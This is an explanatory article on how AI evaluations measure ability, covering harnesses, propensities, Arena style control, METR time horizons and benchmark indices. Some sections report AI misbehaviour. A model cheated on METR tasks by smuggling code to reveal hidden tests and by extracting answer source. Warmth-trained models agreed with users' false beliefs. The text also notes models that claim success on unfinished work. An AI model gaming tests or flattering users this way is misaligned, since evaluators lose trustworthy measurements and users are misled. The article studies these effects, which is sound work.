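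This makes it harder to test a model without tools. ARC Prize's original official test gave models no tools, but the paper acknowledges that a commercial model might use its own tools behind the interface, where a tester can't see them. An outsider who sends questions to a company's service is testing the trained network together with whatever software the company runs around it. If the score rises with the next version, the network may have improved, or the company may have added something that used to be part of a harness.

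The distinction between model and harness is still useful to the developer, who can change one and keep the other fixed. Outsiders can do the same with models whose weights are public. For a closed service, it would be more accurate to say "no tools supplied by the tester" than "no tools".

Developers can also train a model on a particular way of keeping notes or calling tools, which turns a technique that began as human design into tool fluency. Testing the model on an unfamiliar tool may then be the only way to tell whether it has learned a general skill or one specific routine.

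### METR's comparison of commercial and plain harnesses

Harnesses may not always matter as much as the TR87 result suggests. In February 2026, METR found no clear sign that the choice between a plain harness and a polished commercial one makes a big difference. It compared harnesses by time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate.

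METR normally uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals so that the harness can carry out the highest-rated one.

Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start extra agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep to-do lists. Each developer has also optimised its harness for its own models.

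METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and compared the result with its earlier measurement using ReAct. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe. It used the bootstrap to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. This method repeatedly draws a random sample from the original results, allowing repeats, then recalculates both time horizons and records which is longer. A clearly better harness should have the longer time horizon in almost every sample.

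Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages show how often one harness beat the other, not by how much, so they don't prove that the harnesses are equally good.

METR allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whichever harness they used, but the commercial harnesses might have needed more. To check, METR plotted how each system would have scored with smaller limits, counting every run still unfinished at the limit as a failure. The curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

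METR also read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial harnesses had done much worse than its own. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it corrected these errors. Because METR looked for problems where Codex and Claude Code had done badly, this check was more likely to help them than hurt them.

The comparison may have disadvantaged the commercial products in other ways. People normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. METR thinks that prompting the agents not to give up early could moderately improve their results. It also says GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might have suited Codex better, though it doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. Early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with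 ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so each product was probably compared with the stronger of METR's two harnesses for that model.

Powerful tools also gave the models new ways to fail. In one task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used up most of its queries with a script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them.

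### Why the harness mattered more in the games

Part of the contrast arises because ARC Prize picked TR87, a single game, for its large change. Averaging it with BP35 would halve the gain. METR's result covers many tasks, and a harness can help with some and hurt with others.

The starting points were also very different. On TR87, ARC Prize compared a model that had no harness with one that could run code and search its past actions, whereas all of METR's harnesses already let the model act, see what happened and build on it. Adding an essential tool should make much more difference than replacing one with a slightly better version.

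The PRO-LONG results support this explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% with Codex, a polished commercial harness, and adding a plain text log raised the score by 17 points. The log supplied a record that these games required and Codex lacked. Software work may need such a log less, because the files already hold much of the record. An agent can reopen a file to see a half-finished repair, but it can't look back at a game board from 40 moves ago unless someone saved it.

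A model's familiarity with the task probably matters too. Developers train models heavily on programming, so a prompt that tells a model to make a plan and test its work may add little to what it already does. The ARC-AGI-3 games are designed to be unfamiliar, so a hint can help more.

A tester could separate these explanations by using the same harnesses on both kinds of task. If a missing record is the main problem, ReAct with a game log should do nearly as well on ARC-AGI-3 as Codex with one, and both should do much worse without the log. If familiarity matters more, the choice of harness should make a large difference on strange software tasks too, even when the agent has a complete record of its work.

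## Personality: how behaviour changes a score

In METR's runs with Codex, GPT-5 offered further help to a user who was not there, for example "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Habits like this can raise or lower a score, though they are no evidence of how well GPT-5 programs.

A tester can measure personality in this sense by counting how often a model takes risks, asks questions or refuses requests, without deciding whether it has feelings or an inner life. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to answer a medical question but usually send the user to a doctor instead.

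### Measuring a tendency apart from ability

More ability should not make a model worse at a task, but too much or too little caution can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference, using questions so easy that ability should hardly affect the answers.

One example question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will try for the $500. On a scale where −3 is reckless and +3 is very cautious, the "ideal band" for this question runs from −3 to 1. A model within that band will probably choose correctly.

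The mathematics extends item response theory, a statistical method that relates a person's answers to their ability and to the difficulty of the questions. Its usual formula is:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For a propensity, θ is the model's position on the scale, and the band has a lower end l and an upper end u:

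P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first σ becomes small when the model is far below the band, and the second becomes small when it is far above. The factor A rescales the result so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near 0.5 at each end of the band.

A model's place on the scale is the value of θ that best explains which of about 250 questions it gets right. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money but slightly prefers red. It may pick a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but it will switch to blue if the blue pot holds $200. A model that still picks red then has a much stronger preference.

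Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method by instructing models to behave in more or less biased ways. For most models and propensities, the measured value had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructions. Without such instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for caution, which is close to reckless, while Llama 3.3 scored a mildly cautious 0.78. Personality therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the harness's prompt.

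The researchers then tried to predict models' results on 360 questions about short passages, half of which the passage didn't answer. A model too eager to answer will invent something for those, and one too hesitant will withhold answers it could have given. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a model would succeed on each question from ratings of the abilities the question required, then added ratings of how much eagerness it called for. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gets 0.5. The extra ratings raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

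The gain was similarly small on six ordinary benchmarks. It averaged 0.019 when the program had not seen the benchmark before, and was too small to distinguish from chance when it had. Propensities measured this way therefore add little to predictions about short questions. The researchers expect them to matter more in long agent tasks, but did not test this.

Romero and colleagues have since extended the method from four propensities to 28, including conscientiousness, competitiveness and need for power, but they have not yet measured any models with the new questions. GPT-4o wrote each question for an intended band, and GPT-5.1 judged the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of questions, and both ends of the bands were within one level of each other on 83.2%. One level is a large error on a seven-point scale, so the questions need more checking before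 anyone relies on small differences between models.

### Habits that cost marks in automated tests

GPT-5's offers of further help at the end of a response are harmless if the work is already complete. Stopping midway to ask permission can lower a model's score in an automated test, but in an office someone might answer the same question in five seconds and avoid an expensive mistake.

METR suspects that GPT-5 didn't recognise that it was in an automated test, and that the lack of replies made the situation unlike its training. If so, the habit reflects both personality and the model's ability to recognise that nobody is there. A tester could check by stating clearly in the prompt that no user will respond. If the offers stop, the model could work alone but needed to be told that nobody would reply.

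METR also describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR guesses that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list and dislikes unticking them. But Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction to keep to-do lists, so the harness may have encouraged this behaviour. Running the same task without that instruction would help show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

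These are impressions from reading transcripts, and METR doesn't estimate how many marks either habit cost.

Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that can write an attack program but refuses gets the same zero as a model that can't write one. This matters if the test is meant to measure danger, because someone may later find a way around the refusal. Testers should therefore report refusals separately from failed attempts. They should also separate models that admit giving up from models that claim success with the work unfinished, since a user who believes the false claim may not discover the problem until much later.

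### Tests that people judge

A model's manner can affect its score more directly when people do the marking. The voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). This prevents voters from simply choosing a famous name, but they can still see which answer is longer or more neatly laid out.

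The site calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. The chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to 73%. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

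Style control adds the visible differences between the two answers to the same formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values measure differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. Each γ estimates how much one of these features sways voters. The differences are proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as much larger between 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520.

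LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's own account of the method, gives a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length on this scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. One unit of bold text raises it to only about 50.5%. But many models had nearly equal ratings, so even small effects could change their ranks.

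| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These models are old, but the table shows that a shared rank can be misleading. Three of them tied for sixth place, and Grok-2 mini fell 12 places once the ratings controlled for style.

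The adjusted ratings are also an imperfect measure of substance. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length and underrate models that give good explanations. A better experiment would show voters the same content with randomly assigned formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

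Style control also misses anything nobody has measured, such as flattery. In April 2025, LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer who trains a model to win votes can change its tone in ways that a count of headers won't detect.

The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, also found a strong preference for long, formatted answers. That leaderboard controls for loading time as well. The ranking code that Arena now publishes, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, still includes style control.

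According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026 and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if their own company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, it introduced a ranking for factual accuracy alongside the one for preference. Checking the facts separately probably measures accuracy better than trying to subtract style from votes.

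### Making a model warmer

Personality can also change scores on questions with a definite right answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the new replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

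Before warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The training raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points, which is below the paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

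Several checks suggest that the training changed the models' behaviour more than their abilities:

- **Knowledge and mathematics.** Scores on standard tests of both hardly changed, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for this only reduced the average rise in errors to 6.99 points.
- **Training in general.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower.
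- **Prompting.** Telling three of the original models to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, though by less and not as consistently.

The prompting result is especially useful because prompting leaves the trained network unchanged. The effect of sadness is also hard to explain as lost knowledge, since a sentence about the user's mood doesn't remove facts from the model. Another test would be to tell the warm models to answer bluntly. If their accuracy recovers, they still had the knowledge but were less likely to use it.

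The experiment doesn't show that every kind of warmth makes a model less accurate. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, and people who write training data could include examples of kind disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers. Apparently, a model's other behaviour can change even when one safety score stays the same.

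### Whether newer models only seem smarter

Some sceptics argued in 2025 that much of the apparent progress since GPT-3.5 was superficial. They thought newer models had learned to talk convincingly about sophisticated ideas and solve more impressive puzzles, but had not fundamentally improved at general reasoning.

The voting data gives this view some support, because people do prefer certain styles and a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of intelligence. But ARC-AGI-3 is scored by a program that counts moves in a game, so a more appealing tone can't explain the rise in scores from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, though better note-taking or more practice could explain part of it.

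Some of what people call manner is also ability. A model that contradicts itself less often is more pleasant to talk to and better at keeping track of an argument. Knowing when to ask a question is another example. Suppose a tester gives two models some tasks that lack an essential detail and others that are complete. The first model asks a question on 90% of the incomplete tasks and 80% of the complete ones. The second asks on 60% and 5%. The first asks more often, but the second is much better at telling when a question is needed.

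Arena's Steerability score, calculated from real sessions with agents, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would get 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would get 50%, even though the second caused far less trouble. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge, so that models also get credit for being right the first time. Arena says the newest leading models need fewer corrections, an advantage the old score missed.

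## What task length measures

A model that stops to ask an absent user for permission also does worse on METR's time horizon, the measure behind a widely shared chart of AI progress. In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR (2026) explains that this is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually works much faster than the person.

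### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to around 30 hours.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals it hires, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is 2 hours. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them would increase the measured task lengths, and only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Where METR has no reliable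 human time, it uses an estimate.

An agent then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR marks each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This is close to the formula from item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty. Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The logarithms make the step from 1 minute to 2 count the same as the step from 1 hour to 2. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the agent's results, then reads the 80% horizon off the same curve:

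80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

### What makes a long task long

One of the original tasks is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person 3 seconds. Another is to find a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation, which takes 9 minutes. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

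The eight-hour task has more steps than the others, but it also requires specialist knowledge and harder reasoning. Whoever does it must remember what they have tried and keep going when an idea fails. METR wants long tasks to be like this. It wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

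An improvement in almost any trait that contributes to a score can lengthen a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth up to early 2025 to several improvements, including greater reliability and better error recovery, reasoning and tool use. To separate these traits, a tester would need tasks of the same length that make different demands. One four-hour task might depend on a single difficult idea, another might consist of forty easy repairs, and a third might require recalling a detail from the first ten minutes. An agent that fails only the third probably has a memory problem, but its time horizon would not show this because it averages over all three.

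The length of a task also depends on whom METR times. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. METR says its task lengths are closest to the time a new employee or a freelancer would need.

Weaknesses unrelated to reasoning can shorten a horizon too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, maths contests and software tasks. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models processed images poorly.

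### A half-life for AI agents

If long tasks are hard mainly because they offer more chances to fail, a very simple formula should describe the results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

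S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and T50 is the task length at which that chance is 50%. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same formula as for quitting and slipping, with minutes in place of steps, and it also assumes that the agent doesn't recover from a mistake.

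The formula also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is close enough for such noisy data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life formula much less well. Given the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR measured 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 6%, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

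### Whether agents get safer as they go

Perhaps an agent is most likely to fail early in a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change over time and can be written as:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's formula. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong, and he took 0.6 as a typical value of *k*.

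A *k* of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure of 27 minutes but still too long. Matching METR's figure requires a *k* of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models.

Hamilton takes the falling rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people are better at this. If so, the curve would measure something close to persistence. But METR's data records each run only as a pass or a fail, and the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so it doesn't show what happens over the course of a run.

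Ord had raised another possibility in a footnote to his first paper. If tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the failure rate can seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The agent's 50% horizon is then about 3 hours 14 minutes. A single half-life would predict an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, but the true one is 41 minutes, because the agent often fails the hard tasks even when they are short.

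METR's results for GPT-5 show that difficulty does vary this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all six runs or failed all six on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly how reliably it does them.

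The same doubt applies to the comparison with people. People in the original study succeeded on about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those lasting 12. Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours, but his formula gives 0.4%, so people exceeded the prediction by more than he thought. This may be because people are good at correcting mistakes. But the results also combine people of different skill, which produces the same pattern because the strongest people account for most of the successes on long tasks.

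Transcripts could help settle the matter. If the mistake that makes a run fail usually comes near the beginning, whatever the length of the task, that would support Hamilton's explanation. A tester could also chain together small tasks of known difficulty, so that longer chains have more steps but no harder ones.

### What the fitted curve imposes

The 27-minute figure is the task length at which METR's fitted curve puts Opus 4.5's success rate at 80%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on tasks of any length can affect the figure, not just results on tasks of about 27 minutes.

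Failures on very easy tasks affect the fitted curve most. The curve gives an agent almost no chance of failing a task far shorter than its horizon, but real agents occasionally do. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

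Poor results in one range of task lengths can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours. It had failed every task lasting 2 to 4 hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

The Opus 4.5 figures also came before METR corrected a mistake in its software. Until March 2026, the software penalised steep curves, which generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Errors in the task lengths bias the horizons in the same directions. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

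For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves could cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. If both changes applied in full to the original Opus 4.5 figures, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon 54 minutes. Ord's formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, so the gap between prediction and measurement would nearly disappear. This is an extreme case, and METR's ranges come from a later version of the test. Even so, it weakens the evidence against a constant failure rate from Opus 4.5's original gap, a predicted 80% horizon of 93 minutes against a measured 27. GPT-5's mix of tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails is stronger evidence.

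The choice of curve matters even more to someone who needs high reliability. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long with the Weibull as with METR's curve. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven models better than the other did. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no grading errors.

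### When a model cheats

An agent's behaviour can change its time horizon far more than the choice of curve does. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

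METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for breaking the test, which takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

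METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness may explain some of the difference. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed would show how much the model could do without cheating.

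### How far the tasks reach

A time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

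The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 had estimated times, which are less reliable. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, they will distort the growth rate as well as individual horizons, because only the newest models do well enough for those tasks to matter much.

By March 2026, a handful of tasks could greatly change a leading model's result. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite, but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks. Most of the difference came from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of work. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned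 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and "can complete" presumably refers to METR's usual 50% success rate.

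The update also included work that a program can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can mark, so a horizon based on such tasks may reflect that training as well as general ability.

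Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to apply the trend directly to office work, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on less messy tasks of the same length.

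Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. If METR had timed people who were faster by the same factor on every task, the measured task lengths and every model's horizon would shrink by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection to the sample therefore weakens claims about how many hours of work a model can do more than claims about how quickly models are improving.

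### What METR says a horizon means

METR puts more weight on the trend than on any single value. It published an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon and meant those limits seriously. One of the original study's main authors had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same unusual tasks tend to affect them all, but METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

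An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than eight hours. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. An agent may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

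Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. A person on a three-year project gets advice from colleagues and corrections from a manager, but in January 2026 METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent exchanged messages with a person. METR said there was therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do such a project alone or would need the same feedback a person would get.

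## One general factor or several

METR gets one number for a model by arranging tasks by length. Another way to get one number is to combine a model's scores on many benchmarks. This works well only if the benchmarks rank models in largely the same order, and they do. Models that are good at mathematics, for example, tend to be good at programming too.

The agreement could come from one general ability, or from several abilities that have improved at the same time. If there is only one, it makes little sense to ask whether a new model got better at reasoning or became more persistent.

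### From many scores to a few dimensions

A table of benchmark scores has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the columns are unrelated, describing a model fully requires every number in its row. If models that score well on one benchmark also score well on all the others, a single number for each model can reproduce most of the table.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first principal component. PCA then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If someone measured the arms, legs and feet of a thousand people, the first component would probably be overall size. Factor analysis is similar, but it sets aside variation unique to one test.

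Random numbers also produce components, so researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than those in random tables of the same shape. None of these methods shows what a component represents, so researchers choose a name by looking at which benchmarks have the largest weights.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes from the start that one number per model is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced its basic formula:

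score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. With a slope of 6, it predicts 8% and 98%. The steeper benchmark separates these two models better but is little use for comparing GPT-5 with anything stronger.

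Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as scores from other models link those benchmarks. This matters because the data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total.

The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but an ECI of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A model's score can also change when other models get new results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the current version adds Bayesian modelling, which includes uncertainty in the results.

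Ho and colleagues use a single number to represent a model's capabilities for simplicity, though they write that it is "of course not the case" that one number captures them. The formula still works fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Their capability estimate also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Whatever models need for long tasks has therefore tended to improve along with their other capabilities.

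Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimising for different things.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. These indices divide scores by subject, so they don't separate reasoning from memory or persistence within a subject.

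### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores behind the index. The first component, which he called "general capability", captured about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

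The second component was only on the border of statistical significance. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
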